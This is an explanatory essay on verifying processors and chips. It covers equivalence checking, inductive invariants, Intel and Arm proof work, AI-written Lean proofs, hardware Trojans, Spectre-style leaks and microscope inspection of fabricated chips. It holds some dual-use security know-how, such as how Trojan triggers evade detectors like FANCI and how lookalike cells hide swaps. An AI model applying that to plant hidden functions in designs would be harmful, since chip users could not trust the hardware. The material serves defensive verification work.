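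Engineers compare the adders by feeding the same three bits to both. They connect the two sum outputs to an XOR gate, which gives 1 only when its inputs differ, and do the same with the two carry outputs. An OR gate combines the results. The whole circuit, called a miter, outputs 1 exactly when the adders' outputs differ. Engineers use a SAT solver to check whether any input can make the miter output 1.

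The solver tries a value, follows the consequences, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. If a and b are equal, they are two 1s or two 0s, so the textbook carry is a and the textbook sum is c. Both match the outputs of the second adder. If a and b differ, exactly one of them is 1, so the textbook carry is c and the textbook sum is the opposite of c. These also match. No cases remain, so the solver reports that the output can never be 1.

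If one adder is wrong, the solver returns an input that exposes the mistake. For example, if unlucky sampling had fixed the carry at 0 whenever a is 0, the solver would return a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1.

Two 64-bit adders have 2<sup>128</sup> possible pairs of inputs, but the software can compare the adders one column at a time. It first proves that their carries out of the first column always match, then treats those two wires as one, so it can check the second column the same way. With eight cases per column, the 64 columns take 512 cases in total. This also works for Nvidia's unusual adders, because they still compute a carry for every column, whatever order they combine the columns in.

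The matching wires make the proof short. Two multipliers that add up their intermediate results in different orders may have very few matching wires, which is one reason proof tools struggle with multiplication. An engineer who knows both methods can often suggest steps between them.

Registers usually provide matching points as well. After ordinary synthesis, the software pairs each register in the RTL with one in the netlist and compares only the logic between registers. If a program has generated a circuit with completely different registers, the software has to compare how the two circuits behave over time, which is much harder.

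### Properties, induction and invariants

When there is no second circuit to compare with, engineers can state a property that the design must always have and try to prove it. Reddi and Tschand's example is that every request must get a response, which they write in a formal language as "after a request, a response arrives within 1 to 16 ticks". The proof has to cover every state the design can reach, and they estimate that even a simple processor has about 2<sup>10,000</sup> possible states, far too many to check one by one, a problem engineers call state explosion.

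Bounded model checking limits the work by checking only the first n ticks. The software makes a copy of the logic for each tick, connects the copies in sequence, and uses a solver to check whether the property can fail in any of them. This is very good at finding mistakes, but it can't find one that appears after tick n. A fault that occurs only when a 32-bit counter overflows, for example, takes about 4.3 billion ticks to appear.

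Induction can prove that a property holds on every tick at once. Suppose a four-bit counter starts at 0, adds 1 on each tick, and goes back to 0 after 9. An engineer wants to prove that it never reaches 12. Induction requires that the property holds at the start and that whenever it holds on one tick, it also holds on the next. The second condition fails here, because a counter at 11 satisfies the property but would be at 12 on the next tick.

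The design is correct, because the counter never reaches 11. The proof fails because the property is too weak to rule out 11. So the engineer proves a stronger property, that the counter never exceeds 9. It starts at 0, and from any number up to 9 it moves to another number up to 9. Since 12 is greater than 9, the original property follows. The stronger property is called an inductive invariant.

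Software can find an invariant this simple by itself. In a processor, an invariant may connect dozens of registers in different units, and it usually comes from someone who knows the design. But nobody has to trust that person. If an engineer wrongly proposed that the counter never exceeds 7, the check would fail at the step from 7 to 8. A wrong invariant wastes time but can't make a false property pass, so an unreliable AI model can propose invariants as safely as an expert can.

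### Intel drops most of its tests

According to Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), Intel has concentrated on proofs for arithmetic since the Pentium division bug. Its most ambitious published project was on the Core i7. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes how the team verified the part of each core that carries out the calculations for more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small steps into which the processor breaks its instructions. The team used proof as the main check and gave up coverage-driven testing of that part.

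Their main method was symbolic simulation, which puts a letter on each input instead of the 0 or 1 used in ordinary simulation. Each wire then carries a formula, such as "a and b" after an AND gate, so a single run covers every value of the letters. To keep the formulas short, the software replaces some of them with "unknown". An AND gate with a 0 on one input gives 0 even if the other input is unknown.

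For each microinstruction, the team proved that the result always matched the specification, as long as certain conditions held in the surrounding circuits. Most microinstructions needed no special treatment, but the team had to break multiplication and division into steps. To prove the conditions, the engineers wrote an invariant with about 800 parts. It was so long mainly because the chip stops the clock in idle circuits to save power, so a condition that would normally carry over from one tick to the next may not. Kaivola and colleagues call the search for such invariants "something of a black art".

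The project took about twenty person-years, with five to eight people working at a time, roughly the size of an ordinary testing team. Only three bugs in this part of the processor reached the first silicon, fewer than in any other part. By comparison, all the full-chip simulation before tape-out added up to no more than a few minutes of a real processor's running time.

The team had missed five bugs in all, including two that tests of the full chip caught before tape-out. For two of the five, the engineers had not yet finished the relevant proofs. Kaivola and colleagues attribute the other three to wrong specifications. In one of these, the circuit and the specification both reused material from an earlier processor, and neither reflected a change that the designers had intended, so the two agreed and the proof succeeded.

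*Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) calls comprehensive formal verification of these units standard practice in virtually all of Intel's Core projects over the previous two decades. Other companies tend to be more selective. Agrawal reports in *Formal verification of Macro-op cache for Arm Cortex-A77, and its successor CPU* that Arm used proof on one new and critical block, alongside its other checks. Axiomise, which sells verification services, reports in *Formal verification of low-power RISC-V processors* that its proofs found bugs in cores that other engineers had already verified and sent to the factory. Reddi and Tschand still consider an exhaustive proof of an entire modern processor infeasible.

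### Arm checks one instruction at a time

Arm's method starts from the instruction set. *End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal* (Reid, Chen and colleagues, 2016) states a separate property for each kind of instruction. When an add instruction finishes, for example, the destination register must hold the sum of the values the two source registers held before. If those values were 5 and 3, the destination must hold 8, whatever instructions came earlier.

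That last condition catches the difficult bugs. In one processor that could start two instructions at once, an instruction sometimes took its input from the wrong place if it followed a conditional instruction whose condition was false. The shortest program that triggered the bug had five instructions, which had to use particular parts of the pipeline. To write a test for it, an engineer would have had to know how that processor forwards results and what mistakes designers make there. Reid and colleagues wrote about a dozen simple properties, and the software found the sequence in two minutes.

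The properties for all of Arm's instructions come from its reference manuals, which run to over 2,500 pages for the larger processors. The team wrote a program that translates the manuals' formal descriptions into Verilog. By 2016 they had used the method on eight processors and found bugs in all of them. Arm (2017) lists the Cortex-A53 among the processors checked this way.

Most of these proofs are incomplete. Reid and colleagues used bounded checks, which cover instruction sequences only up to a certain length, so a longer sequence could still go wrong. They left floating-point arithmetic and the memory system to other methods. To cover sequences of any length, they would have had to find invariants for each processor.

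To check an addition, the software needs the values in the registers just before and just after the instruction finishes. In a pipelined processor, results are spread across several stages, and some have not yet reached their registers. The engineers therefore also needed each processor's designers to help them write code that collects the right values at the right moment. For most processors, this took about 2,500 lines.

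Some complicated processors were no harder to check than simpler ones. A processor that executes instructions out of order has a unit that puts the results back in order, so the engineers had one place to look. Simpler processors, which keep mostly to program order, spread the same job over several mechanisms. This method could handle a machine-generated processor if results became final in one place, even if nobody could explain how the processor produced them.

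The core that Cheng and colleagues generated is even more convenient in this respect. It finishes each instruction before starting the next, and they chose its registers themselves, so an engineer could state what every register should hold one tick later without studying the pipeline. It also has no multiplier. The hard part would be proving that the logic computes those values correctly within each tick, because it has four million gates and no known matching points. An engineer would have to run a solver to find out whether it would finish.

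### One person, five weeks and proofs that nobody reads

If an AI system writes the invariants and the rest of the proof, people may not have to understand either. Jason Hickey, a formal-methods specialist and former Caltech professor, worked this way in the summer of 2026. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, he describes directing a group of Claude agents for five weeks using consumer subscriptions. They produced a compiler, a small program that switches between tasks, and a chip design that combines a RISC-V processor with a switching network, which is a circuit that routes data. No person wrote any of the RTL or reviewed any of the proofs.

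Hickey gave his requests in English. For each one, an agent had to return an implementation, a specification, a proof that the implementation met the specification, and tests, some of which checked that the proof ruled something out. It also had to return a certificate, a simpler restatement of what it had proved. The proofs were written in Lean, where a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel is sound, any proof it accepts is valid, however unreliable the model that wrote it.

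In the chain from the specification to the chip, Lean covers only the step from the specification to the circuit descriptions that the agents' software generates from it. The next two steps, from those descriptions to Verilog and from Verilog to the netlist, rely on SAT-based equivalence checks. Hickey had no alternative, because in August 2026 no public tool could translate arbitrary Verilog into Lean. The trusted base, meaning everything that must be correct for the result to be valid, therefore includes the solver and the software that reads the Verilog. Three different agents built the checkers for the chain, and the checkers gave conflicting results twice before the agents reconciled them.

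Most of the chip, including its RISC-V core, came from RTL that agents wrote in the ordinary way rather than from Lean-checked artifacts. The version that Hickey first submitted on 10 August had 902 flip-flops, which are one-bit stores. The checked artifacts produced 288 of them, or 32%, and the ordinary RTL produced the other 614. He has not repeated this count on the layout of the final version, which has 1,468 flip-flops. But according to a breakdown of that version's logic cells, 12.9% came from the checked artifacts, mainly blocks that multiply and add.

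There is also no chip yet. The design went to Tiny Tapeout's shared manufacturing run, and the estimated delivery date is 12 May 2027.

Even so, the project is good evidence that people don't need to read proofs. In 37 days the agents wrote more than 320,000 lines of Lean, mostly pure mathematics, which is more than anyone could have reviewed carefully. Hickey reports that no incorrect proof entered the record, but that is true almost by definition, because the kernel rejects incorrect proofs. His log of other mistakes is more informative. Its entries are numbered up to 256 and include claims that the measurements didn't fully support and theorems with misleading wording. He writes that the errors were in statements and designs, although he had classified only the first 78.

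The project provides much less evidence about designs that nobody understands. Hickey met with the agents about once a day to rule on major design decisions, and he spent 37 hours on it in the last five days. He had published the theorem behind the switching network in 1990, so he knew exactly what it should mean. He had also built his own proof system. He does not claim that other people would get the same results, and he withdrew an estimate of what the verification cost after a repeat run changed it by a factor of 52.

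### Provably safe systems and their critics

Three years earlier, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had argued for a much larger version of this arrangement in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They propose that powerful AI systems should run only programs that come with a proof of safety, on hardware that won't run anything else. AI may write the programs and the proofs but not the proof checker, and people keep control of the specification, with AI's help.

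The proposal depends on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that is only 300 lines of Python. The search for a proof grows exponentially with the proof's length. If each step offered two choices, a 40-step proof would have about a trillion candidates. Splitting it into two 20-step parts and searching for each separately would reduce that to about two million. A design with clearly separated parts is therefore easier to prove correct, even if no person ever reads the proof. Companies that wanted proofs would have a reason to make their design programs keep the parts separate.

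For similar reasons, Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of these programs won't be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. They would let a network learn a task and then have AI extract the method as ordinary code. Under this plan, a neural computer would be a step toward a conventional program.

They also argue that nothing else can be safe. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. Since a computer has finitely many states, they reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a capable enough attacker may find. This is correct for a complete description of a finite machine, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a proof short enough for anyone to find or store. One proof would be a list of every state, and for the simple processor that Reddi and Tschand describe, that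 list could have about 2<sup>10,000</sup> entries. The theorem also applies only to the description, so it doesn't rule out attacks on the physical chip, such as heating it.

Andrew Dickson's criticism in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) centers on the gap between a description of a machine and the machine itself. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but only to show that it would run as designed. They had no proof that the lander would reach the ground safely or that a transistor wouldn't fail. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions.

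Dickson also argues that many of the harms people worry about are too complicated to describe formally. Tegmark and Omohundro want machines that make DNA to require a proof of safety first. Proving that a new virus is harmless, Dickson writes, would require simulating a human body for years, whereas in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A reader replied that the real proposal is weaker than the one Dickson attacks, since the machine might only have to be unable to make certain known pathogens.

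In the discussion of *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Omohundro replied that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. He wants to secure infrastructure against attack, for example by proving that a device can't leak its cryptographic keys to specified kinds of adversary. Another commenter accepted that engineers could prove how a program itself behaves, but doubted that anyone could prove it harmless to everything else. A program might send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database, and no specification could list all such bugs.

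Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software engineer, similarly argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that verified software is welcome but cannot replace other work on AI safety.

The critics are persuasive about DNA and databases, but much less so about whether a chip adds correctly. "The destination register holds the sum" is an exact statement about bits, and checking it doesn't require simulating a body. The forecast that AI would soon write long proofs has also held up well, if Hickey's project is a guide. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but expected it to help much less with models and specifications.

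One of Dickson's objections does apply to every chip. Even a perfect proof describes a particular machine, and the owner has to know that it is "this machine", the one on the desk, with the same transistors and wires and no additions. Neither a SAT solver nor Lean can check that. Dickson concludes that proofs about physical systems also need intensive and continuous inspection.

### Who confirms that the statement is the right one

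Suppose an AI system produces a sorting circuit with a proof that each number in the output is at least as large as the one before. A circuit that always outputs zeros has this property, and a proof checker would accept the proof because it is valid. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

Experts make mistakes like this too. Reddi and Tschand show their students how to express the rule that a data queue must never overflow. Their formal version requires that whenever the queue is full and another item arrives, the item count equals the queue's capacity. A queue that overwrote its oldest item with the new one and left the count unchanged would satisfy this requirement despite losing data. Their rule about requests also has a gap, since a single response can satisfy ten requests if it comes soon enough after all of them. These are only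 teaching examples, but someone who saw a successful proof labelled "no overflow" would probably not look any further.

One remedy is to test the specification itself. Reid and colleagues turned Arm's manuals into a program and ran it on billions of instructions from the tests Arm uses for its processors before using it to check designs. *Verifying against the official ARM specification* reports that those checks still found bugs in the specification as well as in the processors.

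A specification that lists what each instruction does is a poor guide to what the processor must never do. In *Formal validation of the Arm v8-M specification*, Reid warns that someone could add a feature and break a basic security rule without anybody noticing. He turned the manual's English statements of such rules into a second, shorter specification. *Who guards the guards?* (2017) describes how software can check the two specifications against each other. Processor designers can review the shorter one even if they know nothing about formal verification. They still have to think of each rule, and a specification that covers only a chip's results leaves out information the chip might leak through timing.

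Hickey's certificates serve the same purpose for a statement that an AI system wrote. The kernel checks that the certificate follows from what was proved, so the claim a reader sees may be weaker than the proved one but never stronger. A certificate can be a simple test. For example, a reader could ask for one showing that the sorting circuit always turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. The agent could not provide it with the faulty specification, because "each number is at least as large as the one before" does not imply that result. The reader would find the gap without reading the proof or the circuit.

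This makes it much easier to review a specification, but somebody has to know what to ask for. Other people's programs have had years to expose mistakes in Arm's manuals. A specification for a new instruction set, such as Frostbite's, has no such history, so people would have to find the important cases themselves or get help finding them.

Hickey tries to do this before the work begins. He writes his objective in prose, has it searched for contradictions and omissions, and then answers questions in a recorded interview. His answers become the requirements, and he sets the criteria for success before an agent designs anything. An AI interviewer might well ask what an adder should do with 15 + 1, but the answer has to come from whoever will use the adder.

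## Hidden functions, information leaks and altered chips

A chip can meet its whole specification and still be insecure because it has an extra function, its timing reveals secrets, or the factory made it slightly different from the layout. For example, someone who wants an adder can specify what it should do with 15 + 1, but few people would think to specify that it must not keep a copy of the numbers or give control of the computer to anyone who adds one particular pair.

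*Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) draws on contests in which teams search an open chip's RTL for flaws that the organisers have planted. It describes functional verification as necessary but not sufficient, because it mostly checks specified behaviour, while an attacker also tries hostile inputs, invalid states and unplanned combinations of parts.

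### Functions missing from the manual

Processors that people designed already contain functions their users don't know about. In 2018 the security researcher Christopher Domas showed that some VIA C3 processors from the early 2000s had a second instruction set, which let an ordinary program take full control of the machine. VIA had mentioned it in a data sheet as an aid to testing but had not published the details. In 2021 Mark Ermolov, Dmitry Sklyarov and Maxim Goryachy found two undocumented instructions in Intel processors that work only in an unlocked debugging mode.

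Such functions usually have an innocent origin, because engineers need access to a chip's internals to test it, but attackers can still exploit them. The security company Kaspersky reported in 2023 that attackers had broken into iPhones using hardware registers that Apple had not documented and that its firmware did not use. Kaspersky guessed that the registers were meant for debugging or testing, or had been included by mistake.

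Outsiders can look for these functions without understanding the chip. Domas wrote a program that ran possible instructions on real processors and recorded those that worked but were not in the manual. An x86 instruction can be 15 bytes long, which allows about 10<sup>36</sup> combinations, so his program had to skip nearly all of them. Standard RISC-V instructions have 32 bits, so a tester running a million a second could try all 4.3 billion in 72 minutes. In 2024 Fabian Thomas and colleagues at CISPA, a German research centre, ran the same instructions on several RISC-V processors and compared the results. They found that T-Head's C910 had a store instruction, apparently a design mistake, that wrote straight to physical memory and bypassed the protections that keep programs apart.

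The same search would work on a machine-generated processor, and it would be worth doing. RISC-V does not specify what a processor must do with bit patterns reserved for future instructions. A human team would usually make the processor report an error. If the examples used to generate a core left those patterns out, the core would do whatever its diagram produced, which could include undocumented functions that nobody had deliberately added. The simplest remedy is to specify the reserved patterns too, so that an equivalence check covers them.

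### Triggers and idle logic

A test can run every instruction without trying every possible value in the registers. A hardware Trojan typically has a trigger, which detects a rare condition such as a particular value, a sequence of instructions or a count of clock ticks, and a payload, which does the damage. Random tests have almost no chance of producing a particular 64-bit value, for the same reason that they would miss a processor error that occurs with only one pair of register values.

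Researchers have therefore looked for the trigger's logic instead of waiting for the trigger to fire. In 2010 Matthew Hicks and colleagues proposed flagging any circuit that never affected an output during the design's tests. In 2013 Adam Waksman, Matthew Suozzo and Simha Sethumadhavan of Columbia University introduced FANCI, which needs no tests. For each wire, it estimates how often a change in one input would change the wire's value. In a full adder with inputs a, b and c, flipping a changes the carry whenever b and c differ, which is half the time. In a circuit triggered by one 32-bit value, flipping a single bit matters only if the other 31 already match, or about once in two billion cases. FANCI reports such wires as nearly unused.

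Rarely used logic can be harmless, however. The RISC-V instruction that jumps when two registers are equal needs a comparison that looks as idle as a malicious trigger on random inputs. In 2014 Jie Zhang, Feng Yuan and Qiang Xu showed that an attacker can also get a trigger past FANCI by spreading its condition over several clock ticks, so that no single wire looks idle.

On a readable design such as VerCore, an engineer could go through the suspicious wires and recognise the comparison for jumps. The core that Cheng and colleagues generated from examples would be much harder to check. In a decision diagram, each test matters only if all the tests before it came out a certain way, so a large part of the core's four million gates may be idle most of the time for legitimate reasons. Many wires would therefore look suspicious, and nobody could say what most of them were for.

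A full equivalence check, if it finished, would reveal any Trojan in the logic between the registers without anyone reading the list, because the Trojan could not act without causing a mismatch. Frostbite has a different weakness because its agents wrote both the specification and the circuits. An extra function in the specification would also appear in the circuits, and the proof would still succeed.

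### Following a secret through the gates

A company can run information-flow checks without knowing what a hidden function would look like, as long as it knows what it wants to protect, which it usually does. An engineer marks some inputs, such as an encryption key, as secret and some outputs, such as a debugging port, as visible to outsiders. Software then checks whether changing the secret inputs could ever change what outsiders see.

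The software can track secret data gate by gate. Suppose an AND gate has a secret bit on one input and a public bit on the other. If the public bit is 0, the output is 0 whatever the secret is, so nothing leaks. If the public bit is 1, the output equals the secret, and the software marks it as secret too. When a marked bit reaches a visible output, the software reports the path the secret took, which helps an engineer judge whether the flow is legitimate. Some flows are, such as encrypted text that depends on the key, and somebody has to list those exceptions.

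These checks suit an unexplained design fairly well, because the marks go on inputs and outputs that the specification already names. However, fast versions of the check mark any wire that might carry secret data. In a tangled circuit where many functions share the same gates, those marks would probably spread until nearly everything looked like a leak.

AI models can also trace information through RTL, but their reading of the code doesn't prove that a design is free of leaks. *LLM-IFT* (2025) tested language models on 17 designs with leaks and 16 without. The models did better when software first broke each design into its parts, but they still missed leaks that passed through several modules. A large machine-generated chip is likely to have many paths that cross several modules.

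### How Spectre got past every functional check

A chip can also leak a secret without any extra function. Paul Kocher and colleagues showed this in *Spectre Attacks* (2018), which described a weakness in most fast processors then in use.

Fast processors predict whether a program will jump, start running the instructions at the predicted place, and discard the results if the prediction was wrong. The registers end up exactly as the instruction set requires. But the discarded instructions may have fetched data from memory, and that data stays in the cache. Suppose one of these instructions reads a secret number, 8, and another uses it to look up position 8 in a table. The processor discards both results, but reading position 8 now takes a few nanoseconds because it is in the cache, while reading the other positions takes about a hundred. A program that times its own reads can work out that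 the secret was 8.

Kocher and colleagues used the effect to read the whole memory of a victim program, and they showed that JavaScript on a web page could get around a browser's protections in the same way. Comparing the processor with a reference model such as Spike would not have revealed the problem, because an instruction set defines what instructions do, not how long they take. Engineers had read the design and could explain it, and they had understood caches and guessing for decades, but they had not asked what the two could reveal together.

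*RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how fixing leaks one at a time went badly for Intel. After researchers found a leak through the cache closest to the core in Intel's processors, Intel had that cache emptied whenever the processor switched between programs. But small buffers inside the cache still held data, and new attacks read it.

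### Stating and proving that nothing leaks

Before engineers can prove the absence of leaks, they have to define one. Marco Guarnieri and colleagues proposed a contract between software and hardware, which Tan and colleagues use in this form:

If ISA(P, M, S) = ISA(P, M, S′), then chip(P, M, S) = chip(P, M, S′)

P is a program, M is the public part of memory, and S and S′ are two versions of the secret part. ISA is what the program would reveal if a simple processor executed its instructions one by one, with no guessing. "Chip" is what an attacker could observe on the real processor, here the addresses it sends to memory and the clock tick on which each instruction finishes. The contract requires that if ISA is the same for S and S′, "Chip" must be the same for both too.

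If the secret were 8 in one run and 9 in the other, the processor in the Spectre example would fetch table position 8 in the first and position 9 in the second. The addresses differ, so the processor breaks the contract. The contract has several versions, with different requirements for the software. In one, a program run in order must never load a secret into a register. Another allows this because encryption software has to load secrets, but the program must not use the secret to choose an address or decide a jump.

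The proof resembles an equivalence check, except that the software compares two copies of the same processor. It runs them with different secrets and searches for any tick on which an attacker could tell them apart. *Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts* (Wang, Mohr and colleagues, 2023) presents the first such proofs for processors at RTL, on three open RISC-V designs. Its tool, LeaVe, searches for the necessary invariants automatically.

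Processors that execute instructions out of order are harder to check. The obvious method needs four machines: two simple ones for the first half of the contract and two copies of the real processor for the second. Tan and colleagues removed the simple pair, because a correct processor already computes the results the simple one would. They added monitoring code that reads those results from the instructions as they finish. On the secure designs they tested, the four-machine method completed no proofs in seven days, while theirs completed every proof. LeaVe could not handle even their simplified out-of-order core.

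Tan and colleagues also found attacks on BOOM, but say that scaling to more complex cores remains a challenge. An earlier team had used a method called UPEC to prove one protected version of BOOM secure. The proof relied on that version making data reads wait until the processor had settled all earlier jumps. *A Deductive System for Contract Satisfaction Proofs* (2026) takes a more general approach, with rules for building the proof step by step, but its out-of-order example is a small model, not the RTL of a real chip.

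### Leaks in processors that programs design

The two-copy comparison does not require anyone to know why a processor is fast. But Tan and colleagues rely on a computer architect to write the monitoring code, which would be difficult for an unexplained core. Arm's checks would face the same difficulty, because they also needed help from people who knew the design.

Automated search for faster designs also tends to add information leaks. The agents that Cui and colleagues used to improve BOOM aimed for correct results and shorter running times. Many optimisations make running time depend on the data being processed, which can expose secrets, and tests of correctness and speed would not penalise this. Any proof for the original BOOM would have to be redone for the new version, with new invariants wherever the agents had changed the core's speculative execution.

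The original processor from the Chinese Academy of Sciences handles one instruction at a time, so it has no guesses to undo and cannot leak information in the way Spectre exploits. Its successor loses a clock cycle whenever its predictor has no answer. Whether it has one depends on the data, so an observer could learn something about secret values from the lost cycles. The solver checks the predictor's answers but not this delay.

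A leakage contract could cover a timing leak, because finishing times are among the things an attacker can observe. But a contract covers only the leaks it lists. Tan and colleagues leave out power consumption, which attackers can measure if they have physical access to the device.

### Comparing a chip with its layout

Most companies send their layouts to an outside factory, where someone could alter the files before production. No proof about the design would reveal the change.

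In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Kison and colleagues tested how well a microscope can detect alterations to a chip. They used four chips that a team member, Thorben Moos, had designed and had made in processes from 90 down to 28 nanometres. They could not alter finished chips, so Moos altered the layouts instead. The rest of the team then searched for differences between the chips and the layouts without knowing what or where they were, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

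The gates sit in the lowest layer of a chip, under all the wiring, so Puschner and colleagues worked from the back. They milled and etched away the silicon, photographed the exposed layer with an electron microscope, and joined thousands of images into one. Software aligned the combined image with the layout and cut out each standard cell. Where the layout had only filler, the software checked for the small metal contacts that a working cell needs. Everywhere else, it compared each cell with a sample of the same type. Each chip had four added cells and six replaced ones.

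| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

Microscope imaging found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells, with 360 false alarms that a person could look through in a day or two. Checking a large chip would be harder. Imaging slightly less than a square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip took 36 hours. A large AI accelerator covers about 800 square millimetres, so one microscope would need more than three years at that rate, and the finer details of a current process would probably slow it further. The method also destroys the chip, so only a sample can be checked. One chip is enough if someone altered the masks,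 because every chip will show the change. But if someone swapped one chip in a hundred during transport, a sample of ten would miss the swap about 90% of the time.

### Cells that look the same

After the three misses, it was unclear whether better pictures would help. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, studied the same images and concluded that the cells themselves are part of the problem. They combined 50 pictures of each type of cell into a clean pattern of contacts, then compared the patterns of all pairs with the same width but different functions. Five pairs had identical patterns in the 28-nanometre catalogue, as did one pair in each of the 90- and 40-nanometre catalogues. Most of these pairs have opposite functions, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on, and an inverter, which flips it.

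To show that this matters, Dorschel and colleagues swapped two or three cells in layouts of Ibex, an open RISC-V core, which disabled the check on whether a program may use protected resources. They did not manufacture the chips. The change is crude, because any test that checks whether forbidden operations are refused would expose it, and they acknowledge that a Trojan with its own trigger would need many more swaps.

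Their improved method found all 40 of the original changes. It checks whether a cell fits some other type better than the one on its label, instead of whether it looks unusual. For the identical pairs, they recommend leaving the nine cell types involved out of the design. An attacker could still use those cells, but would have no lookalike to replace. Leaving these types out increased the area of the 28-nanometre Ibex by 0.013%.

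Factory tests can catch some alterations too. An inverter in place of a buffer always gives the wrong output, so a test that exercises it and checks the result should fail. But *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) points out that these tests are based on the original netlist, so they don't check for added circuits. Chips that test themselves also compress many results into a short signature, and an attacker who knows the scheme can design an alteration that leaves the signature unchanged. Measurements of power and other emissions typically detect only Trojans larger than a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the design, which is at least several hundred gates in a core with 4.3 million.

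None of these comparisons requires anyone to understand the chip. The software checks that each cell on the silicon matches the cell in the layout file, however unusual the design is. Machine generation could make this easier. Companies often buy parts of a chip from suppliers who don't share the details, but a program that generated the whole chip would leave a complete set of files. It could also avoid cells that look alike, if instructed to. Without the layout, an inspector would have to reconstruct the netlist from the pictures and then guess what it was for.

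The comparison assumes that the layout can be trusted, as both teams state. If a design program had added a hidden function, the function would be in both the layout and the chip, so the microscope images would still match the layout. A learned physical device such as a memristor grid would be even harder to check, because part of its function comes from settings that no layout contains.

### Security flaws in AI-written RTL

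The best evidence about what AI puts into a design is about unintended flaws. Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether hardware designed by language models works and whether it is secure. They use the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software and hardware flaws.

*HardSecBench* (Chen, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 924 tasks in Verilog and firmware C. After several rounds of help with functional errors, the models met 93 to 98% of the functional requirements but only 37 to 46% of the security requirements. In a typical failure, the task requires a setting to stay locked after the first write. The model's circuit enforces the lock on the usual route and passes the tests, but a second route into the same register bypasses the lock. Small differences between the models' scores may not mean much, because a Gemini model built the tasks and a Gemini model scored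 highest.

*Unsaid, Unsafe?* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and 98 blocks from real open designs, each in four hardware languages. The averages for five models show the effect of giving them more help.

| What the model received | Works | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A functional description | 76% | 23% | 19% |
| The same, with an instruction to analyse security first | 63% | 54% | 46% |
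| The same, with the relevant weakness named | 60% | 59% | 50% |

The models could evidently apply a good deal of secure design practice, but they didn't until someone asked. Being good at the main task didn't help much with security. MiniMax-M3 passed the most functional tests of the five models, 79%, but only 20% of the security tests.

Yang and colleagues deliberately left security out of the descriptions, and they defend this choice by pointing to OpenTitan, where engineers record protective measures in separate configuration files. None of the 283 measures appeared only in the functional description. Human engineers know to look for such files, but a model given only the description has no access to them. For example, the description of an encryption block must specify the output, but it can omit that the circuit should erase the key afterwards, even when someone interrupts it, because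 the encrypted text is correct whether or not the key is erased.

Yang and colleagues also built a tool that looks for these omissions. A language model turns the description into a list of what the block stores, how sensitive it is and what happens to it. A conventional program then compares this list with known patterns, such as a secret that the block writes but never clears. The model writes a working version first and then changes only what the program has flagged. The tool raised the share of designs that passed both sets of tests to 62%. It works only for weaknesses that people have already described, which in 2017 did not include Spectre.

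### Using AI to find the flaws

AI has done better at finding flaws than these results might suggest. In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used a group of AI agents to look for flaws in three open projects for roots of trust, the small chips or blocks that check a computer's software before it starts. The projects' maintainers have confirmed 64 of the findings as new security bugs in firmware and RTL, 37 of them in one piece of firmware.

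The system found 17 of 34 known bugs with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 10 with the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash. The projects had fixed these bugs after the models' training ended. The best single agents found 12 and 7, respectively. With the smaller model, the reviewing agents wrongly dismissed 8 of the 18 bugs that other agents had spotted, and 16 of 25 issues turned up in only one of five repeated scans, so one clean scan is weak evidence that a design is safe.

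The system depends on information about what the designers intended, because many of the bugs cause no crash or wrong result. In one, firmware accepted a command without checking whether the sender was allowed to give it, which is a bug only if some senders aren't allowed to. Good protection can also look like a mistake. OpenTitan's startup code stores true and false as 0x739 and 0x1d4 instead of 1 and 0. The two codes differ in eight bits, so an attacker who flips one bit with a pulse of electricity can't turn one into the other. MacDonald and colleagues therefore give every agent a summary of the project's conventions and a description, at most 90 lines long, of what needs protecting and from whom.

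A machine-designed chip might have no such conventions to summarise. If a program had duplicated a check, a reviewer would have to work out whether the duplicate was a defence or waste, and a later program that optimises for area might remove it. The agents that generate a design could record their reasons, as VerCore's agent did in English. But the 90 lines about whom to trust depend on how people will use the chip, which a reviewer cannot determine from the gates.

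Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, used an AI system to examine the module that receives commands in an open Nvidia accelerator. The system sent 31 requests without any privileges and observed 30 of them pass through to other parts of the chip. The danger depends on whether the surrounding chip lets untrusted software reach the module, so Hasan and colleagues claim only that the module has no check of its own. Much of this research concerns small pieces of hardware. For example, *LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs* (Santana, Gyaase and Zheng, 2026) evaluates its method on designs with a single module, which cannot contain a leak between modules.

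### What evidence there is of sabotage

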